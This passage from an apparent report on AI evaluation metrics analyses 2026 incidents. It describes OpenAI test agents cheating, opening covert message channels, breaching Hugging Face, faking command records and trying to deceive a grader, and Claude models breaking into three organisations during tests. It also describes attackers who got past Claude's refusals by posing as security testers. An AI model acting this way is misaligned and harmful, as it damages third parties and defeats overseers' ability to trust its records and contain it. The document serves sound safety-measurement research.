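In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models they could score, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. The program would score 0.5 on the average of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe ones, the same as random guessing.

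A language model used as a grader can score responses differently from human experts. Jin and colleagues compared their automated judge with three human experts. The judge ranked responses in a broadly similar order but scored them higher, by 23.8 points out of 100 for resistance to misuse and 18.4 for the harmfulness of answers. Its scores can therefore help compare models, which is how Jin and colleagues use them, but they shouldn't be used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold set by human experts. For example, a model that the experts would score 50 for resistance might get about 74 from the judge and pass a requirement of 70.

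A prominent capability metric can change greatly depending on how attempts are scored. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't consider the figures robust. If a company had promised extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, whether it had to provide them would have depended on the scoring rule.

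No single rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating is right for every purpose. A model that exploits a flaw in a test hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its skill. Counting it as a failure may understate the skill, because the model might have managed the task honestly. Exploiting the flaw is also evidence that the model is inclined to cheat. A company could avoid the ambiguity by choosing the scoring rule when it sets the threshold and by reporting the rate of cheating separately.

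## What incidents with deployed agents show about the chosen metrics

In July 2026, AI agents trying to cheat on one of OpenAI's tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Researchers can use such incidents to check scenario work against real events. They can compare the metrics and scenarios that people published before an event with the quantities that mattered in it. A quantity mattered if a different value would probably have prevented the event or made it much smaller.

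Both companies' agents were being tested, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how agents can cause harm than of how often they do so in ordinary use.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes how OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on this test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a service that supplied them with software, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

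The attack took skill. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities and, in under 13 hours, went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several. A test of hacking ability was therefore a relevant warning. But skill may not explain which agents took part. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and this training may have mattered more than skill. The percentages alone don't show whether it did, because if 95% of all the agents launched also ran on the research model, agents on either model were equally likely to take part.

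The choice of tasks mattered a great deal. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents in ordinary use also face impossible tasks, such as when a hospital asks one to change a record it has no permission to edit. An evaluator could include tasks with no legitimate solution and measure how often the agent stops and reports that it can't finish.

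After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is OpenAI's own result, but it supports the earlier point that the risk can vary greatly at the same capability score.

The number of agents matters too, because rare behaviour becomes likely when there are many of them. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would open a secret channel to the others. An evaluator who runs 100 agents has a 1% chance of seeing it happen, but among 20,000 agents the chance is 86%. Once a channel exists, the other agents no longer have to think of it themselves. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined. Many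 recognised that the attack was outside their task. A test of agents working alone would measure how often one starts such a project, but not how readily others join.

The two reports give different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they already had a general way to produce the right answers. They believed that a grader would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since the agents had little use for answers they could already produce. A metric that counts attempts to look up answers would therefore miss attempts to deceive the grader.

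No such grader existed. An agent could have got full marks on an impossible task by submitting the answer it had worked out, so the same behaviour could have inflated the capability score without any intrusion to draw attention to it.

Some agents also interfered with the records that investigators rely on. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, the agent had faked at least one command, so the record didn't match what had run. All the cases METR found were small trials, but a company that counts unauthorised actions from such records could count too few. METR's own analysis has a related weakness, because the investigators had too much material to read and gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They can't rule out that it misled them.

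### Early alerts and a late diagnosis

OpenAI's agents first gained administrator access to the software service on 26 June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and noticed the improvised message board the agents were then using, but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, removed the access it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The incident-response leaders still didn't understand why the agents' messages mattered, and a new message board appeared on 8 July.

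The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed it a day later. If OpenAI had tracked the time from a compromise to the first alert, the result in June would have looked excellent, at one day, but the time from that alert to an adequate response was 23 days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. A drill could measure both problems by planting signs of an intrusion and recording when staff see them and when they correctly explain what is happening.

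Hugging Face had cut off the intruders by 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies connected their investigations by comparing stolen credentials and other traces that each had found. Players in the Los Angeles exercise asked for a reliable way to trace agents to their owner, and in this incident tracing depended on records from both the victim and the operator. A staged test of tracing should therefore vary whether the operator cooperates, since a criminal operator would not.

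Evidence about the early warnings is weaker than evidence about the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the outside review covered 7 to 13 July. METR gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, but says that virtually all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. Agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May. OpenAI's own account is the main source for that earlier period, which is the best one for learning which metric would have given a useful warning.

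### Three breaches during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, test environments run by a third party, and then gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in which they were supposed to attack fictional targets. The same skills would have produced only a test score if a working barrier had separated the exercise from the internet, so the configuration of the test was the decisive factor.

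*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that three models were involved and that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. This suggests measuring how often an agent stops when it finds signs that it has left the exercise, which capture-the-flag scores leave out. Testers could plant such signs in a closed network without putting a real company at risk.

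The search also gives a count of runs in which nothing went wrong, which is rare. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, reports six affected runs among 141,006 in which a model could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. But the six runs belong to three incidents, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence. The rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity. If a faulty barrier had given only 60 of the runs an actual route to the internet, the rate among those runs would be 10%. A company planning to give an agent internet access would want the rate among runs that had an actual route.

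Detection depended mostly on when somebody looked. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, from Mexico Business News, dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and told the organisations on 27 July. Two of the three had not noticed the breaches, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). A simple metric of this weakness would be the share of test records that someone reviews within a week.

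### An espionage campaign that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers got past the model's refusals by pretending to run legitimate security tests.

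Jackson and colleagues list four ways AI helps attackers in risk models: raising the chance of success at single steps, letting them do more in the same time, lowering the barrier for novices, and coordinating the stages of an attack. The campaign fits the second and fourth well. It provides little evidence about novices, because the attackers were already capable. The effect on success is unclear, because nobody knows how many of the thirty organisations the group would have broken into without AI. Measuring the gain in volume also requires knowing how many it would have attacked without AI. If the answer is ten, AI tripled its attempts, but if it is thirty, AI saved labour without increasing the number of organisations attacked.

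SaferAI published its nine scenarios in December 2025, a month after Anthropic's report, so the match isn't a successful prediction either. The campaign also casts doubt on the estimate in SaferAI's espionage scenario that AI would hinder a skilled attacker. Claude did hinder the group at times, since Anthropic found that it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. But the group was skilled and still gave the AI most of the work, so the group presumably found the help worth the errors. SaferAI also assumes full access to the model, which leaves out the step in which the group had to deceive Claude.

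### What earlier work had named

The table compares the quantities on which the Hugging Face intrusion turned with scenario work published before July 2026.

| Quantity | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Skill at breaking into systems | Named and measured in company frameworks and SaferAI's scenarios |
| Tools and permissions | Named in the EU Code and in the taxonomy of Wisakanto and colleagues, without a standard measure |
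| Tracing agents to their operator | Named by players in the Los Angeles exercise |
| Coordination between agents | Named in passing by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, without a measure |
| Number of agents running at once | Partly named, through computing power in Intelligence Rising |
| Tasks with no legitimate solution | Missed |
| Time from an alert to a correct explanation | Missed |
| Agents risking their own task to help others | Missed |

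Scenario work did fairly well on broad categories and worse on the particular conditions that turned a test into an attack. Some of its successes were easy because the categories were so wide. Unauthorised acquisition of resources, one of the seven indicators that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed, would fit almost any break-in by an agent. Their mention of AI systems coordinating in ways that circumvent human control is more impressive, because it is specific and because such coordination surprised at least one specialist. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra lists five things she had wrong when she began investigating: the number of agents, the amount of messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to make sacrifices for one another, and their efforts to manipulate records. She wrote the list afterwards, so it isn't a forecast recorded in advance,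 but people seldom publish their mistaken expectations.

The sacrifices are the clearest case of a misleading metric. Self-preservation is one of the seven indicators, and evaluators usually look for it by testing whether a model resists being shut down. But several of OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the result would help the others cheat. Such an agent might appear safe in a shutdown test.

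Each of SaferAI's nine scenarios also begins with a human attacker, but in July the agents chose the victim themselves, during a test meant to find out how dangerous they were. An evaluator who took metrics from the nine scenarios would have had no reason to measure how well the test environment was sealed.

The table depends on hindsight. Whoever writes it knows what happened, can describe a quantity in words that match an earlier warning, and has to decide how close the match must be. As with past disasters, a fair count would need judges who haven't seen the earlier lists, and it would include the warnings that didn't matter. For example, manipulation of vulnerable people and drift in a model's behaviour after release, both on the list of seven, played no obvious part in the incidents.

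### Counting what agents do

The incidents strengthen the case for measuring conduct as well as ability, but a metric that counts all violations together can miss a rise in the more serious ones. After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed records from a training run that had contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. Attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task had also become more frequent during training, partly because some of them had earned the agent a reward.

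OpenAI's researchers already knew what to search for when they made these counts, so it isn't clear that anyone would have picked the right categories in May. An exercise might help with this. Its organisers could give players a plain description of the test environment, including the shared software service, and ask what a thousand agents with impossible tasks might do. The players' answers would supply the categories before anyone counted.

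METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with agents from companies other than OpenAI, and refers to a report by the UK AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. An evaluator could measure the effect of unauthorised messages directly by comparing trials in which an agent runs alone with trials in which it can find planted messages inviting it to break a rule. By the formula used for the hospital exercise, detecting a rise from 2% to 20% in the share of runs with an unsanctioned action would take about 44 runs per group, which would cost far less than recruiting hospital managers.

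### Why incidents need a denominator

Suppose a database contains ten incidents with AI agents, and in nine of them the agent had a high score on a hacking benchmark. This looks like strong evidence that the score predicts harm. Whether it is depends on how much work high-scoring and low-scoring agents did without incident. If *i_H* and *i_L* are the numbers of incidents with high and low scorers, and *n_H* and *n_L* are the numbers of tasks they did, then

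rate for high scorers / rate for low scorers = (*i_H* / *i_L*) × (*n_L* / *n_H*)

The first fraction, taken from the database, is 9. The table shows the results for three values of the second fraction, for a million tasks.

| Tasks done by high scorers | Tasks done by low scorers | Rate for high scorers compared with low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 9 times as high |
| 900,000 | 100,000 | The same |
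| 990,000 | 10,000 | 11 times lower |

The same ten incidents are compatible with a benchmark that identifies dangerous agents, one that is useless, and one that is misleading. The last two rows are plausible because companies tend to give most of their work to their most capable agents. A metric's value, as defined at the start, is an average over all cases, including those without harm, so nobody can calculate it from incidents alone.

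Companies could solve this by publishing the number of tasks their agents do, broken down by the permissions the agents have. An easier solution, which epidemiologists use for rare diseases, is to compare the scores in the incidents with those in a random sample of tasks without incident. If 50 of 100 sampled tasks had a high-scoring agent, the odds of a high score would be nine times as great among incidents as in the sample. But with only ten incidents, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 74, so the score could be nearly useless or extremely informative.

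Incidents that nobody finds or reports are harder to correct for. OpenAI relied partly on evidence from Hugging Face to work out what its agents had done, and Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure. A developer that hasn't searched has nothing to report, so its record looks clean even if incidents occurred. Lowenstein Sandler rightly says that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. Outside investigators also have to consider their future access. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside reviews, though it stands by its conclusions.

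Even the incidents that become public are difficult to count. One entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers all three organisations whose systems Claude entered, so the same events can count as one entry, three breaches or six runs. Jackson and colleagues note that, for cyberattacks in general, public records of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's role even when other sources confirm it, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. They also expect attacks made without AI to become hard to identify as attackers adopt it for routine work. Controlled trials would then be perhaps the only way to measure how much AI adds.
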